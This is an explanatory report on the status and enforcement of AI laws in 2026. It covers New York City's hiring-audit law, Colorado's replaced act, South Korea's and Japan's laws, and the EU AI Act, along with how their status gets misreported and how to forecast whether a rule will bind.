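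Safety groups had reasons to support both bills. Encode, a youth-led campaign group, co-sponsored SB 1047 and then the narrower SB 53. A narrow law gives officials incident reports and legal terms, and later bills can build on it. New York largely copied California's approach, Illinois added the outside audits that California had dropped, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress combines a published framework with licensed verifiers. These measures might not exist if supporters in California had held out for SB 1047.

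Colorado, by contrast, went from a strong law to a weak one, and its example may have discouraged other states from passing similar laws. One difference is that California's sponsors lost the argument before their bill became law, then rewrote it with people who had opposed it. Colorado's governor signed a bill he already wanted to change, which gave opponents two years to work against the 2024 act. Nobody had yet received an explanation or won an appeal under it, so few people had anything concrete to defend.

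The new act will at least produce some evidence on whether a weaker law constrains anyone. In January 2028 and 2029, the attorney general must tell legislators how many cases their office has filed, how many companies received time to fix a violation, and how many failed to do so.

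## Laws in force with weak enforcement

A court order keeps Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the state's AI law. No such order blocks New York City's law on hiring software, which has applied since July 2023, but employers who ignored it have faced little risk of enforcement.

A regulator needs five things to enforce an AI rule. The law or the government must name it as the responsible authority. It needs staff who understand the subject, legal powers to demand documents and inspect systems, and a way to find out about breaches. It must also be able to impose penalties now, and these should cost a company more than complying.

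Breaches of AI rules are especially hard to detect. A restaurant inspector can see a dirty kitchen, but a rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether a program or a person made the decision, and so has no reason to complain. An agency can look for breaches itself, but that takes staff. An agency with few staff finds few breaches, and can then cite the low number as a reason not to hire more.

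### New York City's hiring law

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, delayed its start twice while writing the rules. The law covers software that uses statistics or AI to help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation can cost between $500 and $1,500 a day.

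The auditor calculates how often the tool selects applicants from each sex and racial group. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 35 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.35, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.35 divided by 0.5, or 0.7. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool.

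The law passes all four tests for a binding rule. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, measured how employers responded in the law's first months. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top internship providers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 trained students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker would. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct errors.

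| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students did not apply for the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and the law was only a few months old.

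A later, wider search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours and found more audits, but only 116 by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The percentages are not directly comparable, because not all such software scores people and not all of those companies hire in New York. The department kept no public collection of audits that would have made the search easier.

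### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore buy the same résumé-scoring program and have different duties. A company that ranks candidates mainly by score needs an audit, while one that says it weighs the score equally with an interview does not. Each employer decides which description fits its own use, and outsiders cannot check that decision.

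The researchers used the term "null compliance" for cases in which an employer has posted no audit and outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law. The employer may not use the kind of software the law covers, may have decided that its software is out of scope, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and some of them were surely right.

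Employers also have a reason not to post their audit results. The highest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught in a year, the expected cost of posting nothing is $5,475. If it posts a ratio of 0.7, it gives evidence to any rejected applicant who wants to sue for discrimination under other laws. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

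Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the researchers' proposal to define the covered tools by what they do, so that a program that ranks applicants would need an audit regardless of how much weight the employer gave the ranking. The researchers also wanted employers to file their audits in a central database, where a regulator could at least see which employers had not filed.

### What the state's auditors found

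The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had received only two complaints about hiring software, according to Hoodline (2026). When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

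The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, including some involving the auditor's independence and the data behind the results. All 32 came from researchers' lists of employers that had posted audits, so the department's review covered only companies that had made some effort to comply and could not have caught an employer that posted nothing.

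*Null Compliance* had described a department that could act only on complaints. The Comptroller concluded that the law lets the city look for violations on its own initiative, but that the city had rarely done so. If the Comptroller is right, the city could improve enforcement without passing a new law.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's commissioner at the time, had already told the City Council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination, that the previous administration had provided no new resources for the law, and that few people had complained (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach". Her point about resources is fair, since the Council had given a consumer protection agency a technical job and no money to do it. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, given what happened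 to the auditors' calls.

Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that advises employers on these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The accepted changes include better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technology office. The department declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. The changes it accepted will mostly help people who already suspect that software rejected them.

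The department has since become much more aggressive in other fields. Before taking office in January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani complained that many existing laws "are not actually being enforced" and blamed a lack of funding, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani appoints pro labor lawyer to run worker protection agency* (2025). He appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the first results, none of which concerns hiring software. They include a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a lawsuit to shut down another platform.

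By November the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In May a member of the City Council proposed an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. The department now has most of what it lacked in 2023, but it does not seem to have announced a fine under Local Law 144.

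The law has had some effect anyway. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools protects applicants from biased software but leaves them exposed to biased recruiters, and the companies that drop them may be the cautious ones whose tools were least likely to cause trouble.

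### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act covers "high-impact" AI, safety duties for the most powerful models, and transparency about generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The science ministry can order a company to correct a breach and impose fines.

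The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not impose fines. The US International Trade Administration notes that the ministry will generally put off fact-finding investigations as well, apart from exceptional cases. Without investigations, the ministry may know little more in January 2027 about which companies comply than it did when the law took effect. It runs a support desk for companies that want help (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*), but the companies that use it are probably not the ones most likely to break the law.

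South Korea's fines will be small even after the grace period. The maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000 (Park, 2026). A foreign company that earns 10 billion won a year from AI services may have to appoint a representative in the country, and the maximum fine is slightly more than one day of that revenue. The fine would be negligible for OpenAI or Google, and an order to suspend a service would hurt them far more.

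Critics see the delay in enforcing South Korea's AI Basic Act as deliberate. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". A more charitable explanation is that the government was not ready. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes its preparations in 2025 as insufficient. The government was supposed to set up the committees and detailed rules that the Act requires that year. Both explanations may be true. The grace period is "at least one year", with no end date, so the ministry can renew it if it wants a moratorium. If the ministry merely started late, it should have less need to do so.

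### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025, and it was fully in force by that September. The law set up a headquarters led by the prime minister to plan AI policy, and it directs companies to co-operate with the government. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, ask companies for information, and give them guidance and advice, but the law contains no fines.

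Japan's government has the authority and some of the powers that enforcement requires, but it chose not to include penalties in the law. The law is not binding under the four tests, as its text makes clear. During the Grok scandal of January 2026, Japanese officials asked X to improve its safeguards, while an Indian ministry threatened X with the loss of its safe harbour.

Official requests can work better in Japan than elsewhere because large companies there often follow government guidance to preserve their relations with ministries. Foreign AI developers have less reason to. Japan can also still use its older laws on copyright, privacy and defamation, which do carry penalties. Japan's AI law is at least not misleading about penalties. Korea's statute provides for fines, so an official can say that companies face them, but they do not in 2026.

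### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

National authorities have strong powers on paper. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that they can get access to a company's data sets and source code, impose penalties and accept complaints from anyone. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine member states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Twelve, including Germany and France,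 had partly done so, and six had designated neither. These figures are almost six months old, and some governments were then close to finishing. Poland's lower house, for example, had passed its law the week before.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states, and three of those eight were still awaiting a final national decision in April. But *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports that every state met its duty to notify the Commission. CMS is probably counting every body that governments reported, including existing product safety inspectors, whether or not a national law had yet given them a role under the AI Act.

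None of these figures shows how many authorities are working. The Act also requires governments to give the authorities enough money, technical equipment and skilled staff, and a designation doesn't show whether they have done so. The Future of Life Institute's list of nine states leaves out Spain, which set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023 but had not yet decided who would approve the outside assessors, and includes Ireland, which gave the work to 15 existing bodies. The Commission can take a government to court for failing to designate an authority, but such cases usually take years.

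No fine or formal investigation under the AI Act was publicly known by early December 2026. The AI Office may have privately asked developers for documents. The Commission opened its January 2026 investigation into Grok under the Digital Services Act, an earlier law on online platforms that it was already enforcing.

| Law | Who enforces it | How they learn of breaches | Penalties in December 2026 |
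|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A city department with growing staff | Mostly complaints | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Science ministry | Investigations, generally deferred | Up to 30 million won, generally deferred |
| Japan, AI law | None with power to punish | Studies and requests for information | None |
| EU, general-purpose AI models | AI Office | Documents, tests of models, incident reports | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
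| EU, most other AI systems | National authorities, incomplete in 18 states in June | Complaints and inspections | Large on paper; depends on a working authority |

The EU has postponed its high-risk AI rules, so national governments have until December 2027 to finish setting up their enforcement authorities before their heaviest work begins. But the AI Act's bans already apply, and where a country has no such authority, nobody can fine a company there for breaking most of those bans.

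### A slow start or a dead letter

Regulators often reply that early enforcement is always slow and that guidance should come first. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a respectable precedent. It began to apply in May 2018, and critics called it toothless for its first few years. France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, but Ireland, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies, did not issue its first fine of that size until 2021. Fines across the EU have since totaled billions of euros. A regulator that fines companies before explaining an unfamiliar rule also tends to lose in court, and it punishes small firms that misread the rule along with large ones that ignored it.

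GDPR enforcement started slowly, but European data protection authorities received more than 90,000 complaints in the law's first nine months and were investigating large companies well before they fined them. New York's department received two complaints in two years and declined to investigate why there were so few. Most European countries had data protection authorities with decades of experience when the GDPR took effect in 2018, whereas several EU governments have not yet named anyone to enforce the AI Act.

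An absence of fines therefore reveals little in the first year or two. Better evidence comes from what the regulator does in the meantime:

- whether the period of leniency has an end date that officials cannot extend by announcement;
- whether it has hired people to work on this law;
- whether it has opened inquiries or ordered corrections, even without fines;
- whether it looks for breaches among companies that have disclosed nothing;
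- whether more companies comply each year, by a count that somebody repeats in the same way.

South Korea's ministry will have to show its intentions soon, since the minimum grace period ends on 22 January 2027. If it extends the period without having investigated anyone, the IAPP's reading will be hard to dispute. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to blame it for not having brought a case. There would be reason for concern if a developer published a clearly deficient safety report in 2027 and the Office took no visible action.

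New York's law is now in its fourth year, and the department could find out how well employers comply. It could pick 50 large employers at random from those that have posted no audit, and require each to show how it screens applicants and how much weight it gives to any score. If only two or three used tools the law covers, the low number of posted audits would mostly reflect employers that don't need one, and the city might reasonably spend its money elsewhere. If 30 did, the department would have 30 cases and its first estimate of how many employers break the law. This check would cost far less than the department's lawsuits against delivery companies, and it is close to what the Comptroller recommended and the department refused to do.

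## How the status of AI rules is misreported

New York City's hiring law already applies, so its weak enforcement matters. For other laws, public sources sometimes misreport whether they apply yet. A status error misstates a rule's stage, date or scope. In 2026, news sites, databases, law firms and governments all made such errors, several of them about the same Colorado law.

### Drafts written up as law

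Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) appeared two days after two members of Congress released the Great American AI Act. The headline was wrong about both the bill's stage and its scope. The act was still a discussion draft, as the article explained, and it covered only state laws on developing AI models, so it would not have affected consumer privacy law. The summary that the site supplies to search engines was more accurate, because it described a bill that "would freeze state AI development laws".

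The draft covered existing state laws as well as new ones, but the article was unclear about this. It described the draft as taking away the states' power to pass new laws on how companies build AI, then named two existing California laws that the draft would have displaced.

In March 2026 Hyperight's *EU’s “Digital Omnibus” Passes* made a similar mistake by reporting that the amendments to the EU's AI Act had passed. The European Parliament had voted 569 to 45, but only to adopt amendments and send the matter back to committee for negotiations with the Council, according to its record of the file, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June includes a note that it replaces the March amendments. The new dates for the high-risk rules did not change in the negotiations, so Hyperight's readers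 had the right dates, but they could not have known that in March.

Institutions also announce changes prematurely. On 16 June the European Parliament said that the legislation "postpones" parts of the Act, though the Council did not vote until two weeks later. The Council's approval was already close to certain at the time of the announcement, so Parliament's error was much less misleading than Hyperight's.

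### Dates that outlive a change in the law

On 8 June 2026, Tech Times published *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30*, with a subheading that said the country's first real AI enforcement deadline was 22 days away. The article's second sentence called that deadline "effectively dead" because Colorado had replaced the law in May. Tech Times had already declared the old law dead in a 17 May headline, but that headline called the replacement "notice-only", which was also wrong because the new act lets people correct their data and ask for a human review.

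The 30 June date was not an enforcement deadline, because a court order already kept the attorney general from enforcing the old duties. The June headline is technically defensible, since those duties did begin on paper that day.

In *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, an article dated 29 November, Mills (2026) wrote that the EU's transparency rules "still activate on August 2, 2026", although they had taken effect almost four months earlier. The article also describes the duties on general-purpose AI models as live "for nearly a year", which was true in July but not in November. These phrases suggest that Mills wrote most of the text in the summer.

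The same article dates the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models to August 2025. The timeline from the European Parliament's research service shows that most of the Act's penalties began to apply then, but this power took effect a year later.

Databases can go out of date without anyone noticing. In May 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) still listed the state's 2024 act as "Enacted". That label was correct when the entry was last updated, on the day the governor signed the act, but the entry did not mention the act's postponement in 2025.

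The Colorado General Assembly's page on the 2024 act has the same limitation. In April 2026 it still gave 1 February 2026 as the start of the duties, eight months after legislators had moved the date to 30 June. According to a note on the page, the summary describes the bill as enacted, so it was not in error, but a reader who treats the page as a statement of current law will get the wrong date.

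### Old and new laws run together

In July 2026 the website AI Law Tracker listed Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, as enacted, with a date of 1 January 2027. That date belongs to SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 act. An employer who relied on the entry would expect to owe impact assessments and a duty of care from January 2027, and might pay consultants to prepare for duties that legislators had removed.

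The site claimed to have re-checked 1,287 of its 1,288 laws, and it linked each status and date to a government source. Its link for Colorado led to the legislature's page on the old act, which showed the original start date of February 2026. A link to an official page therefore doesn't prove that the page supports the claim.

The state's lawyers have also misidentified the 2024 act. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives it the name of the 2026 act. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), from the same office, cites it as "SB 24-204", which is one digit off. Neither error changes anyone's duties, but a person who looks up SB 24-204 will not find the AI law.

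A correct statement can also look as if it confuses two laws. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that a lawsuit against the old act had suspended enforcement of the new one. This is correct because the court order covers any replacement that Colorado passed in the same session.

### Part of a law taken for the whole

The EU postponed its high-risk rules and left most of the AI Act on schedule, but short titles can omit that distinction. The headline of Mills's November article described a "16-Month Reprieve on High-Risk Compliance" for deployers, the businesses that use AI systems. The version for search engines and social media left out "high-risk", so a person who saw only the link could conclude that deployers had no duties until December 2027. In fact, the Act's bans have applied to deployers since February 2025, and they have had to label deepfakes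 since August 2026. Steptoe told clients that the amending regulation does not suspend duties that already apply.

The Council's announcement of the final vote, republished as the European External Action Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the high-risk rules as "due to enter into force" on 2 August 2026. The rules had been in force since August 2024 and were due to start applying in August 2026. A reader who took the announcement literally would think that lawmakers had stopped the rules from becoming law, when they had only moved a date in an existing law.

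The announcement also said that the extra time for marking AI-generated content had been cut from six months to three, with a new deadline of 2 December. The deadline is correct, but it falls four months after 2 August, when the duty began for new systems. A company that counted three months from 2 August would be ready a month early.

### Guidance mistaken for law, and the reverse

In March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering untested AI models. A TechCrunch headline reported that the country now required government approval for model launches, though the article explained that the advisory was not legally binding. TechCrunch also reported the ministry's reversal two weeks later, but until then someone who read only the headline would have thought approval was legally required.

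India's labelling rules of February 2026 bind its platforms, so it is also a mistake to conclude that the country has no binding AI rules. That mistake comes from ministers' repeated statements that India needed no AI law.

Readers can better judge whether a document is binding in practice by checking what happens to a company that does not comply than by relying on the document's title. In China, for example, providers can hardly launch a chatbot without following a testing document that is formally guidance.

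### Officials who ruled out a delay

On 3 July 2025, European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The next day Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that there was "no grace period" and "no pause". He said the high-risk duties would start in August 2026, as the law then required. On 19 November the Commission proposed to postpone them.

Regnier described the law accurately as it stood in July. Journalists and companies could easily also take his statement as a forecast, especially since only the Commission can formally propose an amendment to the Act. There was already reason to doubt that forecast, since a month earlier Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told national ministers that she would not rule out postponing some parts of the Act if the standards were late.

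Regulators have good reason to deny that a delay is possible, because companies stop preparing once they expect one. Regulators would make the same denial whether or not they were considering a delay, so it is weak evidence of what will happen.

Britain's AI bill, India's consultation paper and Colorado's revised draft rules also missed their announced dates, though officials had no such reason to overstate those timetables. None of the announcements was false when made. Status errors arose when other people repeated the plans as though they had been carried out.

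### Three dates for one adoption

Official sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 8 July. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the adoption at a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg on 29 June.

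The May date cannot be right, because Parliament did not vote on the final text until 16 June, and the Council's record shows that the member states' ambassadors cleared it for the ministers on 24 June. The most likely explanation is that somebody at the research service typed the wrong month.

The other two dates are both defensible. Under the EU treaties, a law of this kind is adopted when the Council approves Parliament's text, which happened on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts, dates the document by its signature. The better date is 29 June for the political decision and 8 July for the final law.

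The research service's timeline of duties is otherwise reliable, and this error concerned a vote in another institution. Official bodies are usually the best source on their own acts but are less reliable on those of other bodies. A company that believed the May date could have stopped preparing for 2 August while the postponement still needed two votes.

### Why the errors keep happening

In both Tech Times cases, the text of the article corrected the headline. At many outlets an editor, not the reporter, writes the headline, which has to be short and match what people are searching for. In early June 2026 many people were probably searching for Colorado's 30 June deadline. A correct article does not fully undo the effect of a misleading headline. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues gave people the same articles under accurate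 or misleading headlines. The misleading headlines affected what readers remembered and inferred, even though they had the full text.

Trackers cause a different problem, because their editors decide what counts as one item. *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* is one of at least six Digital Policy Alert entries for the Council's vote of 29 June. The others cover business registration, testing, cybersecurity, the ban on nudifier apps and an organisational requirement. Separate entries help a researcher who wants every measure on cybersecurity, but someone who counts entries would record at least six adoptions instead of one.

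Trackers also use the same words for different stages. Digital Policy Alert lists Colorado's new act as "in force" on 1 January 2027, when its duties begin, while the legislature gives 14 May 2026 as the act's effective date. Each date is correct for the event it describes, but a reader comparing them might think one is wrong.

Companies that sell compliance services profit when deadlines sound close and penalties sound heavy. AI Law Tracker's description of itself mentions "steep penalties" and invites businesses to check their risk in two minutes. Not every seller exaggerates. Braidwood (2026), who runs the compliance company GLACIS, told readers in June that the 30 June date no longer applied and that the duties start in January 2027, which was more accurate than the Tech Times headline. He did give 12 August as the new act's technical effective date. That is probably the default date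 for Colorado laws that don't specify one, which take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns.

Politicians and campaigners have reasons to misdescribe a rule. Opponents of a bill benefit if people think it is harsher or closer to passing than it is. Sponsors of a weak measure benefit if it sounds strong, as when President Trump called a voluntary accord "morally binding". A minister who wants to avoid a new law can exaggerate existing ones, as Britain's AI minister did when he claimed the country had in effect banned superintelligence.

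### How common the errors are

The cases above cannot show how often people misreport AI rules, because they came from a search for errors. An estimate would need a random sample of articles and database entries, and reviewers to compare the stage, date and scope given in each with the official record.

Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the health research papers behind them and found that 40% contained exaggerated advice. Of the news stories based on those press releases, 58% also exaggerated, compared with 17% of the stories based on the others. Coverage of AI law also relies on press releases, so the same method could show whether most errors begin with journalists or with the institutions and companies they quote. Without such a count, nobody can say whether an ordinary article about an AI rule is likely to be wrong.

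### A checking procedure, worked on Colorado

A reader can check most claims about a rule's status on official pages in under an hour. Suppose the owner of a large block of flats in Denver, who uses software to score applicants, reads in early December 2026 that "Colorado's AI law requires impact assessments".

1. **Find the rule's official number.** The claim fits SB 24-205, the act of 2024. Its page on the legislature's site shows that the governor signed it, so it is more than a draft.

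2. **Look for later changes to the same part of the law.** A bill's page rarely mentions what happened afterwards, so the landlord should search for the part of the state code that the bill changed. Here that is part 17 of article 1 of title 6. The Colorado General Assembly's signed text of SB 26-189 begins by repealing and rewriting exactly that part, and it contains no impact assessments.

3. **Confirm the final step in the official log.** The Colorado General Assembly's page on the new bill records the governor's signature on 14 May 2026. The legislature keeps the record of its own bills, so its date is the one to use if a law firm gives another.

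4. **Find the date attached to the duty.** The listed effective date, also 14 May, covers only a few clauses. The section on notices from deployers, which is the one that matters to a landlord, contains no start date, so the reader has to go to the clause at the end of the act, which sets 1 January 2027.

5. **Check who must obey.** The act covers decisions about leasing homes in Colorado. It applies if the software's score is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. A landlord who rejects people with low scores is clearly covered.

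6. **Identify the enforcer and the penalty.** Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 the landlord would usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

7. **Look for anything that suspends the rule.** Law firms disagree on this step. Davis Polk (2026) makes the January start conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, but the act sets its start date without that condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay the act. The lawsuit leaves the start date alone, but the pause described in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* still shields companies from investigation and penalties for anything they do until shortly after the court rules on an injunction.

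8. **Write the answer duty by duty, with a date.** The result for the landlord looks like this:

| Duty | On 5 December 2026 | On 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | On paper, under the old act; the attorney general cannot enforce it | None |
| Notice that software helps to decide | On paper, under the old act; the attorney general cannot enforce it | Required |
| Explanation within 30 days of a refusal | None in that form | Required |
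| Human review on request | On paper, if technically feasible | Required, if commercially reasonable |
| Risk of a penalty from the attorney general | None | None until the court's protection ends |

The claim that the landlord read is only technically true, and will be for less than four more weeks. Zweifel-Keegan's description of the old act in November as "never implemented" is the better guide to what a business should do.

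The answer should also say when to recheck it. xAI's time to ask for an injunction should run out by late January 2027, so the landlord should check the court's docket and the attorney general's page again at the end of that month. If xAI has dropped the case by then, the duties in the right-hand column may already be enforceable.

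## Forecasting whether a rule will bind

The Denver landlord can look up when Colorado's new duties begin because legislators have set the date. Many companies have to plan around rules at a much earlier stage, when the best anyone can do is estimate the probability that a rule will take effect. Two people who follow the news equally closely often give very different estimates because they have different events in mind.

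### Wording the question

A forecast needs to specify a duty, the companies it covers and a date. "Will Britain regulate AI by 2029?" is too vague to score, because almost any new rule could count as a yes. A better question is whether, on 1 January 2029, developers that sell models in Britain trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations will have to let a public body test each model before release, with a regulator able to fine those that refuse. The answer could be no even if Parliament passes an AI act in 2027.

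Two questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, show how much wording matters. *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) resolves as yes if Congress passes a law that merely penalises states for regulating AI. *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*, about California's frontier AI law, counts a funding condition only if the statute also expressly overrides state law. Ted Cruz's last version of the state-law moratorium, which would have denied states money from a federal fund, would satisfy the first question but not the second.

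The Kalshi exchange, where people bet real money, has its own definition of AI regulation. Under the rules in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a bill counts only if it bans products that use large language models, limits how developers train the models, prevents certain uses, or restricts trade in them. A ban on exporting AI software to one country would count. A law that only made developers publish safety frameworks and hire auditors might not, though most safety advocates would call that regulation.

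Loose wording can also make an event sound more dramatic than it is. In February 2026, forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) gave a 72% chance that a court would stop California from enforcing at least part of SB 53. The figure was probably high partly because a temporary order against one provision would have counted. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), a federal judge refused the next month to block a different California law, on training data, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

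### Multiplying along the stages

A rule has to get through every stage, so the forecaster multiplies the chances. Each number must be the chance that a stage succeeds given that all the earlier ones have. The inputs below are illustrative and do not describe any real bill:

| Stage | Chance, if the earlier stages succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The government introduces a bill | 0.5 | 50% |
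| The legislature passes it | 0.6 | 30% |
| The duty survives in the final text | 0.7 | 21% |
| The duty applies by the chosen date | 0.6 | 12.6% |
| A regulator is able and willing to enforce it | 0.6 | 7.6% |

Every stage has at least even odds of success, yet the rule binds on time only about once in 13 attempts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pointed out in 1974 that people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. Someone who thinks each stage will probably succeed can easily conclude that the rule will probably bind on time.

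A bill can fail even at a stage that looks like a formality. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed the first statewide pause on building large data centres, by 79 votes to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate. The pause would have lasted until November 2027, and the governor had signalled some support, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it lacked an exemption for one project in the town of Jay, and wrote in her veto message that she "would have signed this bill if it had included it" (Mills, 2026).

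#### When the stages share a cause

Forecasters often estimate the probability of each stage separately and multiply them. The result is usually too low, because a government that cares enough to introduce a bill will also work harder to pass and enforce it.

Suppose a government is equally likely to be committed or half-hearted. A committed government has chances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 at the five stages, and a half-hearted one has 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.3. The averages match the numbers in the table. But the committed government succeeds 55% of the time and the half-hearted one 0.2% of the time, so the overall chance is about 28%, almost four times the original result. Most bills introduced in this example come from committed governments, so the chance of passage once there is a bill is 78% rather than 60%.

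Success at one stage can also make success at another less likely. Sponsors often get a bill passed by dropping its strongest duty, as they did with California's and New York's frontier laws. A bill that gains new support may therefore be more likely to pass but less likely to keep the duty being forecast.

### Adding other routes

A government can usually impose the same duty by more than one route, such as a dedicated act, a clause in another bill, or a delegated rule under an existing statute. If three routes each have a 7.6% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.924 × 0.924 × 0.924, or 79%, which leaves a 21% chance that at least one succeeds. For any number of independent routes, the forecaster multiplies together (1 − p) for each route, where p is its chance of success, and subtracts the product from 1.

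Assuming that the three routes are independent tends to overstate the chance that at least one succeeds, because the same minister, lobby or election can decide all three. If the routes succeed or fail together, that chance stays at 7.6%. In a case where they are only partly linked, there is a 20% chance of a favourable political climate. Each route has a 34% chance of success in that climate and a 1% chance otherwise. Each route's overall chance is still 7.6%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 17%.

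Success on one route can also make the others less likely, because a government that has put its duty into one law has little reason to pass a second. If success on one route always rules out the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is the sum of the three chances, about 23%, which is slightly more than under independence.

A forecaster should look for more than one route by which a proposed rule could become binding. In Britain, someone watching from 2024 only for a frontier AI bill would have missed the clause that ministers added to the cyber security bill in October 2026. But a duty that arrives by a different route often covers different companies, so the forecaster has to check the new text against the original question. A ministry's rule also goes through fewer stages than a statute, so it needs its own estimate.

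### Why the default flips after enactment

A proposed rule fails if no one acts, but a duty enacted with a fixed start date applies unless someone changes it. On 30 June 2026, with the EU's amendments almost complete, Angene (2026), in *The Digital AI Omnibus*, reminded employers that the original high-risk rules would apply from 2 August unless the EU formally adopted the postponement first.

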